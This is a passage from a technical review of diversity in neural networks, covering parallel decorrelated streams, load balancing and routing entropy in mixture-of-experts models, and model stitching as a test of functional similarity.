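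On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which test factual recall, four streams did slightly worse than one. The paper's claim that the method preserves knowledge is based on a comparison that again uses the best number of streams for each benchmark. For these three that number is one, which means the method is not used. Doing this in practice requires predicting which questions need recall. A simple rule that chose the number of streams from the prompt's length and its share of questions kept 97% of the best possible performance over all twelve tasks.

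### Decorrelation or capacity?

Giving a single stream larger adapters didn't produce similar improvements, which rules out the extra trainable weights as the cause of the gain. But four streams also do about four times as much computation per token as one, and the single-stream baseline doesn't match that. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar put the extra training compute at 0.008%, but that figure compares a short fine-tuning run with a trillion-token pretraining run. Each fine-tuning step takes about four times as much compute as usual.

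Their ablations, which change one or more parts of the method, are more informative because they all use four streams and similar numbers of weights.

| Four-stream version | D | Average gain on hallucination benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared adapters | 0.9990 | 0.5% |
| Shared adapters, with penalty | 0.9988 | 1.4% |
| Separate adapters | 0.3544 | 2.9% |
| Separate adapters, with penalty | 0.1530 | 4.9% |
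| Separate adapters in attention layers only, with penalty | 0.4112 | 12.8% |

Shared adapters gave a gain of just 0.5%, so extra computation alone helped little. Separate adapters made the streams much less alike even without the penalty, and the gain rose to 2.9%. Adding the penalty then halved D and brought the gain to 4.9%, which is some evidence that decorrelation helps. But the penalty also added 0.9 points to the gain with shared adapters, where D hardly changed, so part of its benefit seems to come from something other than decorrelation.

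Restricting the adapters to the attention layers brought the largest improvement, raising the gain from 4.9% to 12.8%. It also raised D from 0.15 to 0.41, so the most successful version had clearly less diversity than the second-best. There is no attention-only version without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the best result. In a separate, smaller test of nearly the same restriction, the six benchmarks improved by only about 2.6% on average, and two of the three HaluEval scores fell.

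Chakrabarti and Balachundhar also tried to show directly that diversity causes the gain. In a trained four-stream model, they replaced some of one stream's activations with those of another, which raised D by about 0.03. Scores fell by 0.003 to 0.007, a small but statistically significant drop. However, they acknowledge that the replacement also gives the later layers unfamiliar combinations of activations. A better control would disturb the activations equally without making the streams more alike.

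The drop could even be a sign of collusion. The next-word prediction loss applies only to the combined output, so these streams train jointly and none has to be accurate alone. Shifts that vary with the input and cancel in the average could lower D, although constant shifts can't, because the calculation subtracts each unit's mean. Streams that depended on each other in this way would also perform worse when one of them changed. Removing whole streams at test time, as Jeffares and colleagues did with ensemble members, would be a useful check, but the paper reports no such test.

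There seems to be no independent replication yet, and all the experiments use one model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on 20 million tokens. We therefore don't yet know whether the gains would carry over to much larger models. The results for image classifiers give some reason for doubt, since the benefit disappeared as those networks grew.

### When encouraging diversity helps

These findings are compatible if encouraging diversity helps only under certain conditions. The most clearly supported condition is that members are still penalized for their own errors. When β is well below 1, shifting away from the truth increases a member's loss, so diversity is more likely to grow where it adds little error or improves the ensemble. Near 1 that penalty disappears, and even small networks do badly.

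Training for diversity also helps only when enough of the members' predictions are uncertain or wrong. This fits the results for image classifiers, where small ones improved and large ones got worse. It may also fit the parallel streams, which helped a weak model on tests where it was often wrong. But weak members don't always benefit. The small language models in Yunis's ensembles were very poor at predicting Wikipedia text and still gained nothing from diversity losses. The differences between members also have to correct errors, which a general diversity term doesn't ensure.

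Training networks to disagree on data outside the training set may help with this. In a review of earlier methods, Abe and colleagues found that those encouraging diversity on the training set alone improved accuracy by less than two points, if at all. Some methods that used additional data did better, with one gaining up to ten points on one of six datasets. This makes sense if several rules that fit the training data give different answers on the additional inputs. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by grass can both be confident and correct on ordinary photographs of cows in fields. Training them to disagree about a cow on a beach doesn't require either to become less certain about those photographs.

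## Routing entropy in mixture-of-experts models

An ensemble runs every member on every input, so the compute it needs grows with the number of members. A mixture of experts avoids most of that compute by running only a few experts on each token, which is why many of the largest language models use the design. In *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) trained one with 3.14 billion weights that uses only 761 million for each token. The extra weights are useful only if the experts learn different things. Researchers often judge this by how evenly the router spreads tokens over the experts, which they usually measure with entropy.

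### How a layer processes a token

The layer receives each token as a vector of activations, x, and processes it in four steps:

1. The router computes a score for each expert, which is the dot product of x with a learned vector belonging to that expert.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.
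3. The router keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities (the top-k) and usually rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. These are the router's weights.
4. Each selected expert processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose four experts get scores of 2.64, 1.39, 0 and 0 for the token "whale". The softmax turns these scores into the probabilities in the earlier example, 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. If k is 2, the output is a weighted sum of the first two experts' outputs, with weights of 0.78 and 0.22. The other two experts don't process this token and aren't trained on it.

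### Routing collapse and the loss against it

Because only the selected experts learn, a small early advantage can grow into routing collapse. *Function Over Form* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how popular experts receive more tokens and therefore more updates, until a few dominate and the rest are nearly idle.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the feedback loop to two experts. Selecting an expert raises its score with strength a, and all scores decay at rate γ. The softmax divides the scores by a temperature T, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The difference y between the two scores then changes at the rate

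a × tanh(y/2T) − γy.

Equal shares are stable only if a is at most 2γT. Above that threshold, any small imbalance grows until the router settles into one of two lopsided states. With a = 3 and γ = T = 1, one expert ends up with about 93% of the tokens. A slight bias towards the neglected expert then isn't enough to restore the balance. The model's scores don't depend on the token, so the model shows only that feedback alone can cause collapse.

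The most common remedy is to add a load-balancing loss to the task loss. With E experts, it is a small coefficient times

E × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_E P_E),

where fᵢ is the share of tokens for which the router selects expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average softmax probability. Take eight experts with one selected per token. If each has an eighth of the tokens and an average probability of 1/8, the sum has eight terms of 1/64, and the loss is 1. If one expert gets every token with an average probability of 0.9, the loss is 8 × 1 × 0.9 = 7.2.

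*Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (Su and Liu, 2026) analyses this loss. When the experts' shares of tokens match their average probabilities, the loss equals the number of experts divided by their effective number, defined here as the inverse of the sum of squared shares. The loss is therefore lowest when the shares are equal, where it is 1 (or k, if the router selects k experts per token).

A loss near 1 doesn't prove that the load is balanced, because an expert's share of the tokens may not match its probability. If expert 1 has a probability of 0.13 for every token and the other seven have slightly less, expert 1 gets every token, yet the loss is only 8 × 0.13 = 1.04. This state is unlikely to last, because the gradient lowers each expert's probability in proportion to the tokens it receives, and a small change would send the tokens elsewhere.

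Balance also affects hardware speed. Large models keep their experts on different chips, and a layer can't finish until its busiest chip does. If one of eight experts gets half the tokens, it has four times an equal share of the work, and the other chips are idle most of the time. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that preventing collapse and avoiding these delays are different aims. If a model's training text contains far more English than Thai, for instance, it may learn best with unequal shares, although the hardware is fastest with equal ones. He and colleagues separate the two aims by copying the busiest experts onto underused chips, so the router can keep unequal shares.

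### Two quantities called routing entropy

Load entropy is the Shannon entropy of the experts' shares of all the tokens in a text, and it measures how evenly the tokens are spread over the experts. Per-token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the router's weights for a single token, averaged over all tokens. The exponential of load entropy is an effective number of experts for the whole text, while the exponential of per-token entropy is roughly the number a typical token uses.

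"Normalized routing entropy" can refer to either load entropy or per-token entropy, divided by its maximum. *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) uses the term for load entropy, while *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (Hussamuddin and Fayyaz, 2026) uses it for per-token entropy. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and both papers interpret 0 as collapse onto a single expert.

Su and Liu combine the two quantities:

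information = load entropy − per-token entropy.

This difference is the mutual information between the token and the router's choice, or how much can be learned about the token from the choice of expert. The relation is exact if each expert's share of the load is its average routing weight over all tokens. The formula is the same as for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between ensemble members, with tokens in place of members.

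Three example routers illustrate what each quantity measures. Each has eight experts and receives eight equally common types of token, such as numbers, names and verbs. The first router sends every token to expert 1. The second ignores the token and picks an expert at random, each with probability 1/8. The third sends each type of token to a different expert.

| Router | Load entropy | Per-token entropy | Information |
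| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniformly random | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Sorts by type | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |

Load entropy is high when the router sorts tokens among experts, but also when it assigns them at random. Sorting gives low per-token entropy, as does collapse onto a single expert, and a rise in per-token entropy may even mean that the router has become worse at distinguishing tokens. Load entropy minus per-token entropy is high only when the router sorts tokens.

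But that difference is also easy to inflate. If a router permanently assigns each word in the vocabulary to a random expert and keeps the load equal, the difference is also 2.08, although every expert gets an arbitrary mixture of words. Wong and colleagues cite findings that fixed assignments of this kind do worse than learned routing at scale.

When the load is balanced, top-k selection guarantees substantial mutual information between tokens and experts. A token routed to k experts has a per-token entropy of at most ln k, so with equal loads across E experts the mutual information is at least ln(E/k), as Su and Liu show. With 128 experts and eight per token, it is at least 2.77 nats out of a possible 4.85, whatever criterion the router uses. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) argues that a record of the selected experts reveals nearly as much as the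 text itself. Such a record can identify the tokens without showing that the experts differ in how they process them.

### Perfect balance with identical experts

None of these entropies depends on what the experts compute, which is why four identical experts had an effective number of 4 in the earlier example. If all eight experts here compute the same function F, and the router gives them weights w₁ to w₈, the layer's output is

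w₁F(x) + … + w₈F(x) = (w₁ + … + w₈) × F(x) = F(x),

because the weights add up to 1. The layer therefore computes exactly what one expert would compute alone, with an eighth of the expert weights. This holds for all three routers in the table, including the one with the highest load entropy and the most information. If the router doesn't rescale the probabilities of the selected experts, the output changes only by a scale factor.

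Random routing during training pushes experts towards redundancy. Each expert gets a random sample of the same tokens, so they all learn the same task from equivalent data. Experts that start from different random weights won't become exact copies, but nothing encourages them to specialise.

This redundancy reduces how many facts a layer can memorise. Wong and colleagues argue that the number of facts an expert can store depends on how many weights it has. Suppose each of the eight experts can store 1,000 facts. A collapsed layer can store only 1,000. A randomly routed layer can't reliably store more, because a question may reach any expert, so every expert must store every answer. A layer that spreads questions across all eight experts, but always sends the same question to the same expert, can store 8,000.

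The layer stores fewer facts if the last router is unbalanced. If that router sends the questions about half of the 8,000 facts to one expert, the expert can store only 1,000 of those 4,000, and the layer stores 5,000 in total. For this task, an arbitrary assignment of questions to experts works as well as a meaningful one, as long as it is fixed and balanced.

### Whether even routing makes experts redundant

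Omi and colleagues argue that the load-balancing loss makes experts redundant. When the router's probabilities are nearly equal, a tiny change in a token's activations can send it to different experts. Similar tokens then visit many different experts during training, and those experts all have to learn the same things.

An alternative to counting tokens is to penalise the difference between RᵀR and the identity matrix, where R is the router's weight matrix and its columns are the experts' scoring vectors. The penalty is zero when these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. This should preserve the similarities between tokens, so that similar tokens go to the same experts.

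To measure redundancy, Omi and colleagues give every expert the same token, compute the cosine similarity between each pair of outputs, and average over pairs and 4 million tokens. They report the value for the layer with the lowest average. The table also gives perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better.

| Model and balancing method | Similarity between experts | Perplexity |
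| --- | --- | --- |
| 627 million weights, load-balancing loss | 0.0255 | 14.09 |
| 627 million weights, orthogonal router | 0.0044 | 13.69 |
| 3.14 billion weights, load-balancing loss | 0.0241 | 8.52 |
| 3.14 billion weights, orthogonal router | 0.0028 | 8.30 |

The orthogonal router also needed about 36% fewer training tokens to reach the same loss as a router trained with the load-balancing loss. This is a substantial improvement, but I hesitate to credit it to the drop in similarity, because similarity was already close to 0 on a scale that goes up to 1. The measure also includes outputs that the model never uses. Each token goes to only 4 of the 32 experts, so for any token, 6 of the 496 pairs consist of two selected experts. Training could lower the average similarity by changing how experts respond to tokens they never receive.

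A further experiment suggests another explanation for the gain. Omi and colleagues trained the smaller model with a method that balances load by adjusting a bias on each expert's score, without an extra loss. They then added either the load-balancing loss or the orthogonality penalty.

| Balancing method | Experts used within one text | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biases only | 50.5% | 13.71 |
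| Biases and load-balancing loss | 99.7% | 14.15 |
| Biases and orthogonal router | 75.5% | 13.70 |

Biases alone did almost as well as the orthogonal router, so most of the original gain may have come from dropping the load-balancing loss. Over the whole validation set, all three models used every expert. The model that spread each text most evenly across experts clearly performed worst, and the same happened when Omi and colleagues replaced the softmax with another function.

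A similar penalty worked less well for He and colleagues. In their model with 4.8 billion weights, penalising the cosine similarity between the experts' scoring vectors gave the highest perplexity of the six methods they compared, though only by a small margin, which they attribute to expert collapse. Scoring vectors can be orthogonal and still point in directions where the activations hardly vary, in which case they do little to divide the tokens. Omi and colleagues also fix the length of the vectors and start training from an orthogonal router, which may be why their version kept every expert in use.

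### Balancing over one text or many

The results for single texts raise the question of how many tokens the balancing should cover. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) studied this with data that had a known, sensible division of work among experts. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Korean, Hebrew and Thai. Each model had 32 experts and selected four per token, so every language could have four experts to itself.

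The study used two scores. Routing purity is the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from any one language, averaged over experts. Expert utilisation is the sum of the experts' shares of the load, with each share capped at 1/32, so it is 1 when all the shares are equal.

If load balancing acts on each article separately, every expert must process an equal share of every article, so utilisation is 1 but purity is only 1/8. If it acts across a batch with equal amounts of all eight languages, each language can keep its own four experts, and utilisation and purity can both be 1. Load entropy over the batch is at its maximum in both cases.

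Falke and colleagues trained 98 configurations, balancing expert use over 1 to 64 sequences of text. Balancing over more sequences allowed higher purity at the same utilisation, and the models with the best combination of the two usually had the lowest loss. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less. The advantage of using more sequences disappeared when they limited how many tokens each expert could process and dropped the excess, because specialised experts often exceeded the limit.

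Higher purity didn't always improve the model. Falke and colleagues also built a router that sent tokens to experts reserved for their language. When they applied this rule to every token, the model did worse than with learned routing. The model did better than with any of the learned routers when they applied the rule to only about half of the tokens and let the router learn where to send the rest, which included many digits, punctuation marks and names.

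They then trained much larger models, with 9.6 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training text. Utilisation was about 0.96 whether the balancing covered 4, 16 or 64 sequences, but the loss was substantially lower with 64. The gains were largest on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics. This is strong evidence that models with the same load balance can differ in what they have learned. Specialisation is a plausible reason for the lower loss, although purity can't be used to confirm this for text without clearly separate domains.

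Balanced load doesn't imply redundant experts either. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) measures the fraction of uncertainty about a text's domain that is resolved by knowing which experts were selected. This fraction rose towards the deeper layers while load imbalance followed a different trend, so a layer can have both a balanced load and routing that depends on the domain.

### What the router sorts by

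*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues that specialisation comes from the model's activations and isn't a property of the router. The router scores each expert with a dot product, so two tokens with similar activations must get similar scores. The distance between their scores is at most the distance between their activations times the largest factor by which the router's matrix stretches any direction. The paper derives a tighter version of this bound and confirms the pattern in five trained models. However, tokens with very different activations can still go to the same experts.

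The argument also suggests why balancing over a few texts is harmful. Suppose each token's activations are the sum of a shared vector μ and a token-specific part. The shared vector pushes all tokens towards the same experts, so the balancing loss trains the router to suppress μ. In a batch about a single subject, μ may largely represent that subject, and the router then learns to suppress the information that would help it specialise. The proof uses a simplified loss and assumes small scores. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the router suppressed the shared direction in deeper layers. Models that balance without such a loss showed no similar pattern.

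Wang and colleagues compared routing between texts by running three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition math problems. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together processed 80% of the tokens. They defined the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. Different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by only about 60%, which was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems. The choice of experts therefore depended at least as much on which model wrote the solution as on the problem.

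Routing can also change between a prompt and its answer. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a question from a difficult exam and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. Keeping only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but it raised the loss on answers substantially. The other 20 experts would have seemed redundant in a test that used only prompts.

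Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that experts often seem to have no clear speciality because each handles many narrow, unrelated topics. For example, one expert responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". Such topics rarely occur together, so an expert can use the same weights for both with little interference. Balancing over small batches could also make experts seem unspecialised, because it forces tokens on one subject to go to many experts.

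One study tested whether each expert has a single coherent domain by using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break down a layer's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. For each expert, the study selected the 20 features that best predicted when the expert was chosen, used a language model to describe each feature, and grouped all the descriptions into about 50 topics. If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features would fall under one topic, while 20 random features would cover about 16.6. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model, so the experts' features typically covered many topics, but fewer than expected by chance.

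Lasy and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each expert from examples of its 45 most predictive features. They then tested whether another model could use the explanation to predict when the router would select that expert. The explanations scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of the tokens most often routed to each expert. Always predicting that the expert is active would score 0.26. So the routing follows patterns that people can describe, although the explanations miss much of it.

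This limits what purity can measure outside the testbed. An expert that handles both code and spices would have low purity even if it did something useful and distinct for each. Features that predict the router's choice describe only the tokens an expert receives. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing.

### More experts in use, no detectable gain

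Hussamuddin and Fayyaz compared two models with very different routing on the same task. The models classify recorded utterances as angry, sad, neutral or excited from the words, the sound of the voice and the speaker's movements. Both have seven experts, use no balancing loss, and combine the outputs of all seven without top-k selection. In the first model, a weighted sum merges the three kinds of input before they reach the router. In the second, each kind first goes through an attention mechanism that draws on the other two.

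| | Weighted sum | With attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-token entropy, from 0 to 1 | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| Experts in use for a typical input, out of 7 | 1.88 | 3.25 |
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 67.8% |

Here each utterance is treated as one token. Per-token entropy more than doubled, but the difference in accuracy was well within the variation between runs. The first model's most collapsed run used only 1.53 experts for a typical input, yet it had the highest accuracy of that model's six runs, at 71.6%.

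Per-token entropy alone can't show whether the routing improved, since it would also rise if the router spread every utterance over more experts. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz report some signs of better sorting. In the most collapsed run, one of two experts had the largest weight for 99.1% of test utterances, and three experts never did. In the one run they show for the second model, the four emotions went mainly to three different experts. They suspect that the experts had not learned complementary functions, so the router was separating inputs that the experts then treated alike, but they didn't compare the experts' outputs directly.

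The experiment is too small to rule out a useful gain. The routing figures come from three runs of each model and the accuracies from six, and the first model's accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 71.6% when only the random seed changed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −4.7 to +7.3 points. The attention mechanism also adds weights and changes the experts' inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

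### When curing collapse improves a model

Kiselev's experiment on handwritten digits suggests that balancing helps when the experts are small. The model had two experts with only four hidden units each, and Kiselev added a bias that favoured one of them. Without a balancing loss, a stronger bias made the load more uneven and lowered the accuracy. With the loss, the load stayed more even and accuracy didn't fall in the same way. Kiselev notes that collapse hardly matters if the experts are wide enough for one to do the task alone. Collapse may also matter little in the emotion classifier, which has only four classes to separate and 3,838 utterances to learn from.

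Balancing has clearer benefits in language models, which have far more to learn than one small expert can hold. He and colleagues record which tokens each expert processes as a row of ones and zeros, and count the positions at which two experts' rows differ. The total of these distances is fixed, so their training penalty makes the distances as equal as possible. Perplexity was higher without the penalty, when the experts collapsed, and when the penalty was too strong. At the best setting, the 4.8-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 8.443, compared with 8.460 for a load-balancing loss computed over the whole batch. In a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 6.086 and 6.099, and the score on a test of trivia questions rose from 52.9% to 58.3%. Balancing with biases had already reached 57.2% on that test.

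He and colleagues attribute the improvement to specialisation as well as balance, but their penalty doesn't measure specialisation directly. With one expert per token, the distance between two experts is the sum of their loads, so equal distances mean equal loads. With several experts per token, the penalty also discourages particular pairs from appearing together too often, but a router that chose experts at random would also satisfy it. Any specialisation has to come from the task loss, which has more influence on routing under this penalty.

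Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, use separate terms for balance and specialisation. They divide the experts into groups, which can sit on different chips, and observe that experts in balanced groups may become redundant because they all learn from similar tokens. One term evens out the load between groups. Another concentrates the router's probabilities for each token, which lowers per-token entropy, the opposite of the change in the emotion classifier. After training on 58 billion tokens, their 7-billion-weight model had 5.6% lower perplexity and 40% better load balance than OLMoE-7B.

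## Tests of functional diversity and what each can miss

Whether a difference between two parts counts as functional diversity depends on the task. Suppose a layer has one direction for an animal's shape and another for the background. The background direction is useless at best for naming the animal, and it causes mistakes when, say, a cow is on a beach. But naming the place requires the background direction, and the animal's shape is irrelevant. The activations are the same for both tasks, so no score computed from activations alone can be right for both.

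A claim of functional diversity means little unless it names the tasks it counts, and that set has to lie somewhere between every possible task and the training task alone. Counting every possible task would exclude only noise unrelated to the input, because any direction that responds to the input in a repeatable way is needed for some task, such as predicting whether that direction's activity is above average. Even the random serial number that inflates LiDAR would count as functional. Counting only the training task is too strict, because a classifier that already recognises cows by grass gains nothing on that task from also detecting their shape.

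### Removing a part

The most direct test is to measure the loss on the chosen tasks before and after removing a part. Removing a direction means replacing each input's activity along it with the average over all inputs. Removing an ensemble member means averaging only the other members' outputs. Removing an expert means stopping the router from selecting it, so that its tokens go to the next-best expert.

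If removing part of a network raises the loss, the network relies on that part. This test easily detects the 95 noise directions from the earlier effective-rank example, since removing them doesn't change the loss.

However, removing one part at a time can miss useful parts that are redundant. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cow" if it detects either grass or the shape of a cow. On photographs of cows in meadows, removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, but removing both makes the classifier miss every cow. Testing them separately therefore makes both features look useless, although the classifier needs the shape feature to recognise a cow on a beach. Parts can also be removed in pairs, but a layer with 100 directions has 4,950 pairs, and there are far too many larger groups to test.

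Useless parts can also look important because other parts depend on them. Let s be a signal with variance 1 and n be unrelated noise with variance 9. One unit carries s + n, another carries −n, and the next layer adds them to recover s exactly.

| Unit removed | Output | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | s | 0 |
| The unit carrying s + n | −n | 10 |
| The unit carrying −n | s + n | 9 |

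The second unit contains no information about s, yet removing it does almost as much damage as removing the first. Dropping members from a colluding ensemble raises its error for the same reason.

Letting the network adapt after the removal helps separate these cases. If the next layer can adjust its weight on the remaining unit, the error falls from 9 to 0.9. If the first layer can retrain too, it can stop adding the noise, and the error falls to 0. But with enough retraining a network can replace nearly any part, so nearly every part seems dispensable.

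The result also depends on the test data. In the earlier experiment on gpt-oss-20b, keeping only the most-used experts in the last layers did little harm on prompts but substantial harm on answers.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested similarity indices by removing weaker directions from the later layers of image classifiers and measuring how much accuracy a linear probe lost. A good index should give a larger difference when the probe loses more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between CKA's difference and the lost accuracy was 0.57 in ResNet-18 and 0.49 in a small vision transformer. For PWCCA, which is less dominated by the strongest directions, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.83.

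### Swapping one part for another

Removal tests whether the network needs a part, while substitution tests whether another part could do the same job. Substitution works well for experts because they all take the same kind of input and return the same kind of output. A researcher can send expert 1's tokens to expert 2 and measure the change in loss. A layer with four identical experts would fail this test because the loss wouldn't change, even though its effective number is a perfect 4.

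A rise in loss after a swap is harder to interpret, because the replacement may be worse at everything or may do the same work in a different format. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that swapping layers fails even between two networks that are identical except for the order of their units.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined the front of one CIFAR-10 classifier directly to the back of another that differed only in its starting weights. The cross-entropy between the combined network's predictions and those of the second network averaged 6.99 for one architecture and 4.69 for another. By comparison, giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30. The combined network therefore did much worse than guessing, although the two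 original networks had learned the same task.

### Model stitching

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015, adds a small layer to translate between the two formats:

1. Take the first layers of network A (the front) and the last layers of network B (the back), and freeze their weights.
2. Join them with a layer that can only multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant vector.
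3. Train this joining layer, and nothing else, on the task.
4. Compare the combined network's error with B's own. The difference is the stitching penalty.

A small penalty means that A's early layers can supply what B's later layers need for this task, while a large one suggests that the two networks differ functionally. The joining layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself.

Csiszárik and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights could nearly always be stitched together. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the stitched networks came close to the original accuracy at most layers, and the worst stitch still kept 80% of it. Wider networks were easier to stitch. Bansal and colleagues got similar results with ResNet-18, where stitching networks with different starting weights added at most 3 percentage points of error. On ImageNet, stitching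 a network trained with labels to one trained without them added at most 5 points. The added error was large when the layers before the stitch were untrained, particularly if the stitch was late in the network.

Bansal and colleagues also found that a weaker network could improve when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on more data, for longer or with more units. A similarity index can't show this, because it measures only how much two networks differ, not which is better.

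### Where stitching and CKA disagree

In the comparison of networks trained with and without labels, stitching worked throughout, but CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Irrelevant activity may be one reason for the low values. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation. If the original has five directions of variance 1 and each new coordinate also has variance 1, the CKA between the two versions is √(5/1005), or about 0.07. The stitching penalty stays at zero because the joining layer can give the random coordinates zero weight.

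Csiszárik and colleagues found that as they trained a joining layer, the stitched network's predictions improved while the CKA between the translated activations and the ones they replaced fell. They then stitched a network to itself and added a penalty on CKA. CKA dropped below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, whereas ordinary stitched ResNets had averaged a CKA of 0.92.

They also restricted the joining layer to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Directions chosen by training on the task gave better accuracy than those chosen to reproduce as much of the activity as possible. The directions with the most variance are therefore not always the most useful, which is a problem for any test that removes directions in order of variance.

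*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two measures theoretically, arguing that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching. This doesn't conflict with the experiments, because such a bound limits the error when alignment is high but still allows networks with low alignment to stitch well.

### When unrelated networks stitch together

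More seriously, stitching can succeed between networks that have little in common. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined late layers of small ResNets to much earlier layers of other networks and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the joining layer was producing activations different from those the receiving layers normally get, but which happened to give the right answers.

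Balogh and Jelasity confirmed this suspicion using ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers. They compared ordinary stitching with direct matching, which fits the joining layer, without labels, to reproduce the back's usual activations. One can score direct matching by the stitched network's accuracy or by the remaining distance between activations. The table shows how often each method rated the correct layer as the most similar.

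| Method | Same layer, same network (ResNet / transformer) | Matching layer, other network (ResNet / transformer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary stitching | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% / 100% | 93% / 25% |
| CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |

Under ordinary stitching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Even when the stitched network was accurate, a detector trained on the back's normal activations could usually tell the activations produced by ordinary stitching from normal ones almost perfectly.

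Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that two networks can be stitched together even when they use entirely different information. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then connected the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network and trained the joining layer on colour patches, with each colour standing for a digit. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on the patches at every layer where the two were joined, although its front had never received a digit. Stitching also worked when they replaced the front with random vectors grouped into ten clusters.

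At the last layer, this is possible because a classifier's activations form roughly one cluster per class, and a matrix can normally map ten clusters to any ten points. The joining layer can therefore map the "red" cluster to where the digit network's cluster for 0 would be. Successful stitching may mean only that both networks separate the inputs into the same classes.

Balogh and Jelasity argue that failure to stitch is better evidence of a difference, because the joining layer has so many ways to succeed. Smith and colleagues object that training may not have found a good translation. Csiszárik and colleagues did find that some joining layers got stuck when they started from random weights, but starting from the direct-matching solution worked consistently. A failure from that starting point is therefore more convincing.

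A real difference between networks isn't necessarily useful. Untrained early layers are very different from trained ones and have a large stitching penalty, but they would add nothing to an ensemble. The test must therefore also check that each network can do something useful by itself.

### Testing what a network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to fix ordinary stitching by also comparing what the two networks ignore. Their procedure changes the data used to train the joining layer:

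1. For each training photograph, start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the front's activations at the joint are almost the same as for the photograph.
2. Give this generated picture to the complete second network, and record its predictions or internal activity.
3. Train the joining layer to reproduce that response from the front's activations.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary photographs, and measure how closely its probabilities match the second network's.

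Suppose the front recognises cats only by a coloured pixel added to every cat picture. The generated picture then needs the right pixel, but the rest can remain noise. The second network detects no cat in it, so the joining layer doesn't learn to translate the pixel into "cat".

Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a front in this way on CIFAR-10, with a differently coloured pixel for each class. Without the pixels, its accuracy was barely above chance. In the deeper layers, it still scored as highly similar to a normal classifier under ordinary stitching, but under the new test the agreement quickly fell to chance. Normal networks with different starting weights lost much less agreement. Under ordinary stitching, the joining layer also readily used coloured pixels that were in neither network's training data, and the new test largely prevented this.

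CKA computed on the generated pictures also revealed differences that standard CKA missed, but it could differ a lot from the new stitching score. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no true measure of functional similarity exists to check either one against. They tested only image classifiers.

One version of the test failed a basic check, because a large vision transformer didn't stitch properly to itself. The test may also be too strict for some purposes. The generated pictures can look like noise, and two networks could respond differently to them but identically to every real photograph. That would count as a difference on this test, but not as functional diversity on tasks that contain only photographs.

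### Paying for diversity only when the task succeeds

These tests require too much computation or are too indirect to use at every training step. Another approach is to keep a simple diversity score in the objective but make its value depend on success. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) does this for agents that learn by trial and error. The score measures diversity in what an agent does rather than in its activations, but the design could apply to either.

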